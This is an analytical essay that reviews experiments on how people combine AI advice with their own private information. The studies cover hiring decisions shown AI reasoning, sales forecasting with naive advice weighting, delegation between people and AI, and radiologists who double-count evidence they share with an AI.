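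1. Participants studied the ten past decisions without the fit ratings and answered questions about three of them.
2. They judged 20 candidates on education and experience.
3. They studied the same ten decisions again, now with the fit ratings, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this information.
4. They judged 20 more candidates on all three ratings.

For each candidate, participants decided whether to hire, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final, so a perfect score would have added $6 to their base pay of $4. They did not learn during the experiment which decisions were correct.

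The researchers randomly assigned 250 people to see no reasoning, 250 to see a brief version and 252 to see an extensive one. The brief version was a paragraph with one argument for the recommendation, and the extensive version had three arguments. The words appeared one after another, as they do in commercial chatbots, and participants had to wait for the text to finish before deciding. Participants shown no reasoning saw a notice that the AI was thinking, which stayed up for as long as the brief version took to appear.

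| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the fit rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the fit rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Fall in agreement (percentage points) | 11.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All these figures are for final decisions. Once participants had the fit rating, every group overrode the AI more often and became much more accurate. But those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more than those who didn't (p < 0.001 for both brief and extensive reasoning), and their accuracy rose by less (p = 0.042 and 0.002, respectively). The length of the reasoning did not clearly affect agreement, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies of persuasion had generally found that longer arguments were more convincing.

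Chen and colleagues conclude that reading the reasoning made people trust the AI too much, which crowded out their own knowledge. "Crowded out" is a strong term for an effect of this size, because even with extensive reasoning, accuracy rose by 15.0 points, more than four fifths of the 18.2-point gain without reasoning.

### Did the reasoning crowd out private knowledge?

The gain in accuracy is the difference between two scores, so a smaller gain can come from a lower later score or a higher earlier one. Suppose everyone reaches 80 per cent with the fit rating, but people start from 62 per cent without reasoning and 65 per cent with it. The gains would be 18 and 15 points, much like the real ones, and the reasoning would have done no harm. This is a serious possibility, because Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information.

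The agreement rates limit how much of the result this can explain. Before participants had the fit rating, extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 points. If it only turned some overrides into agreement, it raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points, even if all of those overrides would have been mistakes. The gains differed by 3.2 points, so at least 1.2 points must come from lower accuracy once people had the rating. For brief reasoning, the gains differed by 2.0 points, and the same calculation attributes at least 0.7 of those points to lower accuracy with the rating.

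These limits would not hold if the reasoning also helped people choose which recommendations to reject. They also don't account for sampling error, which could matter for differences as small as one point. A more direct test would compare the groups' accuracy in the last 20 decisions, when everyone had the fit rating and only the reasoning differed. The tests that Chen and colleagues report in their text compare the gains instead. The reasoning probably reduced accuracy when people had private information, but by less than the difference in gains suggests.

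Another difficulty is that the decisions with the fit rating always came last, after 20 rounds of practice and a second look at the ten cases. Some of the 18.2 points may be due to practice or retraining, while tiredness may have lowered the figure. All three groups went through the same stages, so the order alone can't explain why their gains differed. But by the time the fit rating appeared, two of the groups had read 20 arguments about education and experience. They may have got used to judging candidates in those terms and been slower to use the fit rating. If so, they lost private knowledge because of a habit from earlier rounds rather than trust in the recommendation on the screen. Giving some participants the fit rating from the start would help to separate these two causes.

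The agreement rates also cast doubt on the idea that reasoning affects private knowledge in particular. Without reasoning, people overrode the AI on 11.3 per cent of candidates before they had the fit rating and 22.7 per cent afterwards. With extensive reasoning, they did so on 9.3 and 18.3 per cent. Extensive reasoning thus removed 18 per cent of overrides when people had no private information and 19 per cent when they had some. Brief reasoning removed 12 and 18 per cent, so it may have had a somewhat larger effect when people had private information, but the evidence is weak. If reasoning always removes about a fifth of overrides, it removes more of them when there are more to begin with, which would produce the smaller fall in agreement observed when people received the fit rating.

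*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes a similar pattern in an experiment with four ways of presenting advice. Between the first and the fourth, the share of trials in which people followed correct advice rose from 50.8 to 58.0 per cent, while the share in which they corrected wrong advice fell from 10.9 to 8.9 per cent. That is close to what would happen if people agreed with the AI more often whether or not it was right. More agreement improved accuracy there because the AI was usually right, but it would have reduced accuracy in the hiring experiment once participants knew something important that the AI didn't.

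The simplest explanation of the hiring results is therefore that seeing the AI's reasoning made people defer to it more in general, so they made fewer good overrides. It may also have made them use the fit rating less. The researchers could test this by estimating how strongly the rating affected final decisions in each group, among candidates with the same AI recommendation. They could also compare initial and final decisions. If people who saw the reasoning switched more often from a correct initial decision to the AI's wrong recommendation, they must have lost those overrides after they had already used what they knew.

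Chen and colleagues had hoped that reasoning might help people judge the AI, because a model's unedited reasoning often contains doubts and contradictions. But the unedited version was too long, so they showed participants shortened ones. For the extensive version, they asked Gemini to write three reasons in support of the decision, in the first person, as if it were still deciding. For the brief version, they asked for a clear decision and ruled out phrases like "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read a one-sided case for the recommendation, with most of the signs of doubt removed. The researchers point out that commercial chatbots also show shortened reasoning, but the experiment provides little evidence about how people would respond to reasoning that expressed uncertainty.

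### How much less should people use what they know?

As with the photo, some loss of value is reasonable when the advice is good, so to show that people use their private information too little, researchers need to know how much an ideal decision-maker would use it. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, makes this comparison for radiologists. They judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Without the AI, the history brought radiologists closer to a fully informed assessment, especially in the cases where it was most valuable. When they also had the AI's predictions, the pattern reversed, and they ended up further from that assessment in the cases where the history should have helped most.

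*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* estimates that the history lost about 2.6 times as much value as it would have for an ideal decision-maker, who would also give it less weight because the AI made the evidence from the image more precise. The radiologists didn't seem to make less effort, but they paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. Only the most skilled groups avoided the loss. This is stronger evidence of crowding out than the hiring experiment because it accounts for the part of the loss that is reasonable. However, the 2.6 figure depends on how well the statistical model represents an ideal radiologist, and the study tested the effect of showing people a prediction, not the reasoning behind it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, another experiment with radiologists, also varied access to contextual information and AI predictions.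 It found that contextual information improved their performance, while AI predictions did not always do so.

Participants in the hiring experiment were given personality fit as a number, whereas the radiologists had to read a history and decide what it meant for the image. Personality fit was private because the AI didn't have it, but it was not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Participants didn't have to notice anything about a candidate, wonder whether their impression was fair, or put it into words, and the ten worked examples showed them how the rating was related to hiring. About six in ten participants had some experience of hiring, but none had met these candidates.

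A manager might be less willing to give up her own impression than a number on a screen, because she formed it herself, or more willing, because she can't defend it against three paragraphs of argument. Chen and colleagues are also unsure about experts, who may have more confidence in what they know but may also be more impressed by an AI that uses the language of their profession. The researchers also gave their participants an advantage that most managers lack by telling them exactly what the AI did not know.

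## Knowing which of one's information the model lacks

At work, people often have to guess what information a model has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with staff at a child abuse reporting hotline. A risk model used administrative records, while the staff also had what callers told them. Some realised that the model didn't use information from the call, but others didn't, and they wanted the software to make this clearer. When people don't know what information a model lacks, it is hard for them to do anything more sophisticated than average their own judgement with the model's.

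### The same weight for every case

Suppose a planner forecasts the sales of two products. The model's forecast is 100 for each, and her own is 130 for each. She knows of a promotion that will add 40 to the sales of the first product, and the model has no record of it. She has no extra information about the second. If she averages the two forecasts, she gets 115 for each product. But if the model's forecast correctly reflects the shared facts, the right forecasts are 140 for the first product and 100 for the second.

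Both her forecasts are 130 only by coincidence. For the first product, she thought the shared facts pointed to 90 and added 40 for the promotion. For the second, she thought they pointed to 130 and had nothing to add. So she should keep the 40 and drop the 90 for the first product, and ignore her forecast for the second.

A weighted average of 100 and 130 can equal 140 only if one weight is negative. Her weight on advice would have to be minus one third, so she would raise her forecast after hearing a lower one. This is correct here, though it may feel perverse, because she can tell from the model's forecast of 100 that she was too pessimistic about the facts they share.

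In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe *naive advice weighting*. People take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights in every case, whether or not they have valuable private information.

Averaging can look successful to a firm that checks only the totals. Over the two products, the equal average has a mean squared error of 425, compared with 800 for the model and 500 for the planner, so the planner and the model have achieved complementarity by the usual test. Averaging is sensible for an analyst who doesn't know where the two numbers came from, but the planner knows where her 130 came from and ignores that knowledge when she averages.

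A slightly more general version shows when this matters most. Assume the model makes the best possible use of the shared facts. The gap between the planner's forecast and the model's is then U + e, where U is the worth of her private information and e is her error in reading the shared facts. If the two are unrelated and each averages zero, the best constant rule is to keep this share of the gap:

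Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e))

Var is variance, the average squared size of a quantity that averages zero. Suppose her reading of the shared facts is typically off by 20 units, a variance of 400. She also has news about half of the products, good or bad, that is typically worth 40 units, a variance of 1,600, and no news about the other half. The errors below leave out luck, which affects every method equally.

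| How the planner reaches her final forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Follows the model | 800 |
| Keeps her own forecast | 400 |
| Uses the best constant weight (keeps two thirds of the gap) | 267 |
| Uses one weight for products with news and another for the rest | 160 |
| Takes the model's forecast and adds only what her news is worth | 0 |

The figure of zero assumes that she knows exactly what her news is worth. If she were typically off by 20 units there too, the last figure would be 200, compared with 267 for two separate weights and 343 for the best constant weight.

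If she had such news about every product, two weights would be no better than one. A constant weight is a problem when people have valuable information in some cases and none in others, which is probably normal at work. For example, the manager gets a revealing answer from some former employers and polite generalities from the rest.

### Three experiments on sales forecasts

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for the habit by asking people online to predict demand for 20 products, with an algorithm's predictions available. As expected, people tended towards giving the algorithm's predictions a constant weight. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. The researchers estimate that this raised prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

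The same person makes these two opposite mistakes, so telling her to trust the algorithm either more or less would correct one and make the other worse.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested *feature transparency*, which means telling people which features the algorithm uses. Prediction error fell by 25 per cent. The algorithm can remain a black box, because the planner only needs to know that its inputs include last year's sales and the price but not promotions.

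A third experiment tried to move people away from averaging altogether, so that they would depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced error by 34 per cent. In the example, the planner moves from the fourth row of the table to the fifth. Instead of asking how far to trust her 130, she asks what she knows that the model doesn't and how many units it is worth. The two percentages come from separate experiments, so the nine-point difference is only a rough guide to how much the additional step helps.

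Feature transparency has a different effect from the AI's reasoning in the hiring experiment, which made people agree with the AI more often. A list of the model's inputs helps people work out which of their own information the model lacks, but gives them no new reason to accept the forecast because it contains no argument for it. The list can still mislead them about a feature that the model receives but barely uses, such as the dates of an applicant's earlier jobs. A manager who sees "employment dates" on the list may assume that the model has accounted for the two-year gap.

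### Reminders that did not clearly improve accuracy

Holstein and colleagues ran a similar test with less encouraging results. They recruited 664 people in the United States, partly through Facebook groups for home buyers and property investors, and asked them to predict the sale prices of houses in an unnamed town. Everybody saw eight features of each house and a simple linear model's prediction. The researchers had trained the model without three of those features (the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of materials and finish), which lowered its accuracy from 80.6 to 69.8 per cent.

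Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. The researchers chose the houses so that the missing features pointed to a higher price for half of them and a lower price for the other half. Otherwise, participants could have succeeded by always predicting a higher price than the model did.

One group was not told what the model lacked. Another read a message at the start that named the three missing features. The last group read the same message and, with every house, also saw a reminder that highlighted the three features in yellow and suggested taking them into account.

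| | No message | Message at the start | Message and reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much closer to the true price than the model, on average | $17,466 | $15,560 | $20,226 |

Every group improved on the model, but neither kind of message made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. The reminders did change how people arrived at their predictions. Holstein and colleagues fitted an equation relating each person's prediction to the model's forecast and the three missing features. The equation's mean squared error was a little over half as large in the group with reminders as in the others. All of that reduction came from people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale.

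The researchers conclude that reminders led these experienced participants to rely more on a combination of the model and the missing features. The evidence for this is mixed. The weights that experienced participants gave to the forecast and the three features were not significantly different with reminders than without, but their predictions followed those weights more closely. They may have stopped using their own theories about, say, the age of a house, or a few of them may have stopped making wild guesses. With only 172 experienced participants, fewer than 60 per group on average, a few wild guesses can dominate a squared error.

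The written comments are better evidence that the reminders worked as intended for some people. One experienced participant described starting from the model's prediction, assuming that it took "an average stance" on the features it couldn't see, and then moving the price up or down. This is almost exactly what Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted people to do in their third experiment. The participant's assumption is also statistically sound. The model was trained on houses with every sort of finish, so its forecast was in effect for a house with the finish usual among similar houses. A poor finish was therefore a reason to go below the forecast, not just to add less to it.

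Another participant, who had read the message only at the start, drew the opposite lesson. This person said the predictions had been no help at all, "especially since they were missing information", and had looked mainly at the bathrooms and the quality of the materials. Knowing that a model lacks some information can thus lead people to disregard its predictions. Holstein and colleagues suspect that this happened more widely, because the opening message increased errors among less experienced people, though that result was only just significant. Their analysis also allowed for differences between houses but not between people, although each person made 12 predictions. Ignoring differences between people usually makes chance results look more significant than they are, so the increase in errors may not be real.

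### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Holstein and colleagues' study, people's predictions were about $2,800 closer to the true price with reminders than with no message, which is the direction Balakrishnan and colleagues would expect. The reported standard error means the true effect could range from slightly less accurate predictions to predictions roughly $6,000 closer per house, so the study did not show that reminders are useless.

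Still, 25 per cent is a large reduction, and Holstein and colleagues found nothing so clear. Their explanation, which fits their data well, is that participants had already found out what they needed to know. Participants had eight features to consider and saw the true price after each practice house, so they could notice for themselves that the model went wrong on houses with an excellent finish. Across all the groups, 80 per cent said they had taken at least one of the missing features into account. People who already use the information have little to gain from a reminder. Call screeners at the hotline, by contrast, have hundreds of features in front of them, and people in such jobs may learn the outcome months later or never.

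Another likely reason is that the private information was spread differently. In the house-price study, people had the same three extra features for every house. These features were more useful for some houses than for others, but people always had something to add, so a constant weight does relatively little harm. Balakrishnan and colleagues were interested in people who have valuable information only some of the time, and who therefore have much more to gain from knowing when to depart from the model.

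The three features also differed in value. When the researchers put them back into the model, the rating of materials and finish raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points and the bathrooms by another 4.6, but the heating added only 0.8, because the other features already gave the model most of the same information. A message that highlights all three in the same yellow suggests that they matter equally. Less experienced people who had read the message tried to use the heating during practice but had stopped by the test. Only 4 per cent of participants mentioned it afterwards.

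An experiment could separate these explanations by varying whether people get feedback and whether they have private information in every case or only in some. If the explanations are right, a list of the model's inputs should help most when people get poor feedback and only occasionally have useful private information. The manager is in this position because she waits a year to learn how well an applicant sells, and only some of her calls reveal anything.

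### Asking for the news and leaving the arithmetic to the model

If people are poor at combining their knowledge with a forecast, a firm can ask them only for the knowledge and let an algorithm combine the two. For this purpose, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) recommends asking people for a *private information adjustment*. For the promoted product, the planner would answer +40 rather than give her full forecast of 130.

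The adjustment has an advantage over a full forecast only because people make random errors, so there is no advantage for perfectly consistent forecasters. The advantage grows with people's error in handling the shared information and shrinks with their error in handling the private information.

A small model gives the same pattern. As before, U is the worth of the planner's private information and e is her random error in reading the shared facts. Let v be her random error in valuing the private information. Her full forecast differs from the algorithm's by U + e + v, while her adjustment is U + v. The algorithm has learnt from past cases how much of each answer to believe. The mean squared error that remains is

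with the full forecast: Var(U) × (Var(e) + Var(v)) / (Var(U) + Var(e) + Var(v))

with the adjustment: Var(U) × Var(v) / (Var(U) + Var(v))

Suppose Var(U) is 1,600 and the two error variances are 400 each. The full forecast then leaves an error of 533, and the adjustment leaves 320. If she reads the shared facts more erratically, so that Var(e) is 900, the full forecast leaves 717, but the adjustment still leaves 320 because e does not affect it. If instead she is very unsure what her news is worth, so that Var(v) is 1,600, the full forecast leaves 889 and the adjustment 800, so it hardly matters which question the firm asks. If e is always zero, the two formulas are identical.

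A consistent mistake is harmless because the algorithm can learn it. If the planner always overestimates what the shared facts imply by ten units, the algorithm can subtract ten, but it can't correct an error that varies from day to day. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supported these predictions.

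An algorithm can learn to correct exaggeration in the same way. The supply-chain planners who raised their forecasts too readily had some real market intelligence, and a firm with good records might find that sales usually rise by half as much as they predict. It could then halve their upward adjustments automatically, although planners who found out might start doubling them to compensate.

A more serious weakness is that the adjustment depends on people knowing which of their information is private, meaning that the model lacks it. The manager may remember the telephone call but assume that somebody has entered it in the file. If she is asked for an adjustment, she says zero, and her knowledge is lost. In a full forecast she would mark the applicant down because of the call, and an algorithm with enough past cases can recover part of what she knows from the gap between her forecast and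 its own. The same is true of the physician who relies on a patient's breathing without realizing it. The adjustment therefore suits people who know what the model lacks but use the shared facts inconsistently, while the full forecast is safer for people who can't tell which of their information is private. A firm could reduce the risk by showing the model's inputs next to the question, which would combine feature transparency with the adjustment.

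Asking people to explain their judgments can also make those judgments worse. Holstein and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who tried to write down their criteria moved towards ones that were easier to state but less reliable. A manager who has to justify her adjustment may cite the applicant's two-year gap, which is already among the model's inputs, because she can't describe what bothered her in the interview. Asking her only for a number avoids this problem.

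### Models that ask

A language model can ask the user, unprompted, for information it lacks. The manager then no longer has to work out what to tell the model, but the model has to guess what she knows. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, leading models were only slightly more likely to uncover hidden facts that would change the plan than similar-sounding facts that wouldn't.

A model can easily find some gaps, such as a blank field for the delivery deadline on a form, and request the missing information. The inherited client is harder to find because no field is blank. The model would have to come up with the possibility that an excellent sales record might depend on a single customer. This kind of theory about how sales records come about led the manager to telephone the former employer. A model trained on a great deal of text could well come up with it, but it could also come up with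 fifty other possibilities, and the manager won't answer fifty questions about each applicant.

An open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" takes less of her time, but she again has to work out what the model has already taken into account. A chatbot could make this easier by first listing the facts it has about the applicant and then asking what is missing or wrong. She would only have to compare the list with her memory of the call, though busy people might not read it carefully.

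### Who should choose the cases

An organisation can assign each case to either the person or the model instead of combining their forecasts. The natural arrangement is to let the person keep the cases she is confident about and hand the rest to the model.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) studied delegation between people and an AI in classifying images in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. The AI was more accurate than the people on average. When the AI passed cases to people, the two together outperformed the AI alone, even if the people were weak at the task. When people passed cases to the AI, being able to delegate didn't help them, because they lacked what the researchers call *metaknowledge*, an accurate idea of what they could and couldn't do. Dislike of the AI didn't explain the result, as participants seemed to appreciate the help and followed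 a sensible strategy.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 images and a person about 70, and she keeps 50 images and gives the model the other 50. If she doesn't know which ones she is good at, she will get about 35 of hers right and the model about 40 of its 50. The total is 75, which is worse than leaving all the images to the model. If she can pick out images she finds easy and gets 48 of them right, the total is 88. If the model chooses instead, it gives her the 30 images it is least sure about, of which it would have got 15 right, and gets 65 of the remaining 70 right. If she is right about 21 of her 30, the total is 86, and she didn't need to know anything about her own ability.

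Advice from an AI may make metaknowledge worse. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 people faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. With access to the AI, people almost stopped declining, whether they asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often as people without the AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made them more careful, but they still declined much less often than people without the AI.

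The loss of accuracy is weak evidence about AI advice in general, because the researchers picked questions that would produce it. It is also reasonable to answer instead of declining if one has a source that is usually right. The rise in confidence is more worrying for a firm that lets people decide when to rely on themselves. If the manager feels surer of an answer because a model supplied it, her confidence no longer shows whether she knows something of her own. This is another reason to record her judgement and her confidence in it before she sees the model's forecast.

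In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, an economic study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they underestimated the AI. This fault differs from naive advice weighting, in which the weight may be right on average but doesn't vary as it should, though one person can have both faults. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

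This policy agrees with the results of Fügener and colleagues, and it spares people from having to judge their own knowledge. But a model's confidence is computed from its inputs, so there is no reason for it to be lower when the decisive fact lies outside them. The model would predict with high confidence that the professor with the broken leg was going to the cinema. It would be just as confident about an applicant with record sales, so the firm would hire him without consulting the only person who knew about his client. A model's confidence can be a good guide to where it needs help when people and the model look at the same picture, but it is a much poorer guide when people have private information.

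Suppose the model is confident about 700 of 1,000 applicants, and the manager has a decisive private fact about 40 of the 1,000, spread evenly. If the firm sends her only the uncertain cases, it loses 28 of the 40 facts. If it sends her every case, it can use all 40, but she may wrongly override some of the model's 700 confident recommendations, most of which are sound. Even if she uses all 28 facts correctly and each one reverses a mistake, reviewing the confident cases improves decisions only if she makes fewer than 28 mistaken overrides among the other 672, or about one in 24. The firm could instead let the model decide the confident cases unless she reports a specific fact that is missing from its inputs. That would protect most of the sound recommendations from her general impressions, but only if she can recognise which facts are missing.

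## Evidence that both sides share, and the error of counting it twice

People who don't know what a model lacks may leave their private information unused. They may also count the information they share with the model twice. Advice that only repeats this overlap should not make them more confident, but agreement can feel like confirmation even when both opinions come from the same X-ray.

### A second reading of the same X-ray

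The error is easiest to see in odds. If the odds that a patient has a disease are 2 to 1, the probability is two thirds. Each separate piece of evidence multiplies the odds.

Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia. The chest X-ray shows a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, so it multiplies the odds by 4. The doctor has also read the patient's history, which mentions no cough. Such a history is half as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, so it halves the odds. An AI model has read the X-ray but not the history.

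| Evidence counted | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| X-ray (the model's answer) | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| X-ray and history (the right answer) | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| X-ray, history, and the model's answer as if it were new | 8 to 1 | 89% |

The doctor had the right answer before she consulted the model. If she treats the model's 80 per cent as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by 4 a second time and ends up at 89 per cent. Her answer should be lower than the model's, because the only thing she knows that the model doesn't is a reason to doubt pneumonia.

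The model's advice gave her no new information and made her judgement worse. Two thirds of patients like this one have pneumonia, so raising her estimate from 67 to 89 per cent increased her expected squared error from 0.222 to 0.272. She could have avoided the mistake by starting from the model's odds of 4 to 1 and multiplying only by the likelihood ratio for the history, much as the planner could take the model's forecast and add only the effect of the promotion.

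Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest on some of the same evidence. The example is extreme because the doctor and the model get exactly the same information from the X-ray. Two readers of a real image notice different details and make different errors, so a second reading usually adds some information, though less than a different test would.

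It can even be a reason for the doctor to lower her estimate. Suppose she took the shadow as multiplying the odds by 9, and a model that reads X-rays more accurately puts the figure at 3. That suggests she has read too much into the shadow. If she counts the model's 3 as new evidence, she wrongly raises the odds to 27 to 1.

### Double-counting in the laboratory

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for this error with evidence they controlled completely. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container from the estimates of four equally reliable computers. In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw those four numbers, while the other saw the first computer's 12 and its average with each of the other three estimates (10.5, 11 and 6).

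Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number can work out that the other number is 9. The best guess for both was 7.75, the average of the four original estimates. But someone who averages 12, 10.5, 11 and 6 gets 9.88, because this gives the first computer's estimate, 12, five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.05 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, on a scale where 0 is the best guess and 1 is the plain average of the messages. With higher pay, the median was still 0.65. Most people either corrected for the repetition fully or hardly at all. The median fell to 0 when there were only two messages to combine, and the vast majority answered correctly when they saw the repeated and unrepeated versions of the problem together, so participants could evidently do the arithmetic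 but many didn't notice that it was needed.

People who neglect correlation can still undervalue a second source. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones. They explain this by a second error, a tendency to overestimate how precise signals are. So a person may double-count a model's advice when it repeats what she knows, yet give it too little weight when most of it is new.

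### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz looked for these errors among professionals in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In the August 2026 version, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. Along with each X-ray, the researchers showed them an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had read only the X-ray, and the radiologists had to answer a question about this correctly before they could begin.

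For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The researchers used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each judged 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
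- 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI and then the same 50 with it.

The first design avoids any problem with memory but can't show how a radiologist changed her mind about a particular patient. The other two can, although the third mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look.

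Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the judgements of five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital, who saw both the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average probability this panel gave it was above 50 per cent. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants. It scored 0.85 on a measure of how well predictions rank patients with a finding above those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the participants' judgements would have scored 0.88.

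The radiologists' error was the gap between the probability they gave and the panel's verdict, which was counted as 0 or 1. It averaged 0.226 when they had only the X-ray. Seeing the patient's history reduced it by 0.009, or 4 per cent. Seeing the AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, which can't be distinguished from zero given the standard error of 0.004. The predictions did move the radiologists' own probabilities nearly a fifth closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored it.

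The history therefore contained private information that the radiologists could use. On average, the history helped them about as much with the AI's predictions as without them, but this comparison is too imprecise to rule out that the AI cancelled the whole benefit. The result therefore does not contradict *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, which found that radiologists lost much of the value of the history when they had AI predictions.

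### Too little weight, and no allowance for overlap

The average of zero combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when they put a finding close to zero and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. To explain the pattern, the researchers fitted an equation for how radiologists revise their beliefs:

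log final odds = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds)

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction multiplies the odds. An ideal decision-maker would have b and d both equal to 1 and use a factor that allows for what she has already seen in the X-ray. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26, d = 0.88 and a factor without this allowance. The radiologists gave the AI much too little weight relative to their own reading and treated its prediction as if it came from a separate test.

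In the pneumonia example, a doctor with these habits turns her 2 to 1 into about 2.6 to 1, or 73 per cent. That is only slightly above the correct 67 per cent, because giving the model too little weight mostly cancels the double-counting. If the model's factor of 4 had come from a blood test she hadn't seen, the right answer would be 89 per cent, but she would still say 73. Her habits, like a constant weight on advice, do much more harm when the model's evidence is new to her than when she has already seen it.

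The equation also suggests why uncertain predictions did harm. The panel judged about 15 per cent of these findings to be present. An AI prediction of 30 per cent means the finding is probably absent, but it is twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If she had already noticed the same faint shadow, she would raise her estimate when she perhaps ought to lower it. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists gave higher probabilities with it than without it, whereas an ideal decision-maker would have given lower ones.

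The researchers then sorted the radiologists' unaided judgements by what the AI's prediction should have done to them.

| What the prediction should have done | Share of judgements | Change in radiologists' error | Change for an ideal decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved them at least as far as new evidence would | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moved them the same way, but less far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
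| Moved them the opposite way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The AI greatly reduced the radiologists' error in a quarter of judgements and moderately increased it in the rest, so the average change was almost exactly zero. One would expect this pattern from people who double-count shared evidence.

The measure of error can be higher for an honest probability than for an overconfident one, which could exaggerate the harm. If a finding has a true probability of 30 per cent, an honest answer of 30 has an expected gap of 0.42, while an answer of 0 has an expected gap of 0.30. Radiologists who became properly less sure would therefore seem to get worse. This can't be the whole explanation, since an ideal decision-maker scored on the same measure would have improved in all three groups. However, that benchmark also corrects the radiologists' habit of overstating probabilities, so the last column of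 the table shows a larger improvement than the AI alone could have contributed.

The evidence for double-counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists underweight the AI. The version of the equation that ignores overlap fitted best for all three groups of findings the researchers tried. But when they first corrected each radiologist's unaided probabilities for over- and underconfidence, the estimates changed to b = 0.60 and d = 0.64, which is almost equal weight. Much of the apparent underweighting may therefore reflect how radiologists use percentages. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky traced the imbalance mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information, so the two experiments also point to different causes.

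### One reader or the other

If showing radiologists the AI's predictions doesn't help on average, a hospital might do better to divide the patients between the radiologists and the AI. The researchers worked out the best division for airspace opacity, using the AI's prediction to decide who should judge each case. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. They also had to weigh missed findings against false alarms, and they inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist considers a missed finding about twice as bad.

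If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, up to 51 per cent. Most of those should go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists judge every case, the best division reduces both the cost of mistakes and the time spent.

This advice depends on the radiologists' errors. If radiologists combined the evidence ideally, hiding the prediction from them would never help, and many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI. Because the rule uses only the AI's prediction, it can't identify cases where something in the patient's history matters. It also treats each finding separately, although a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check one finding can check the others in little extra time.

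### The panel and the age of the AI

"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five experts, who had read the same histories as the participants in one of the conditions. The histories may have brought those participants closer to the panel partly because both groups had read the same notes, whether or not the participants also got closer to the truth. The researchers repeated the analysis with several other standards of accuracy.

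| Standard | Effect of history on error | Effect of AI on error |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's verdict, present or absent | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Panel's average probability | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| Panel's verdict, clear cases only | −0.004 | +0.007 |
| Other participants who saw the history | −0.014 | +0.008 |
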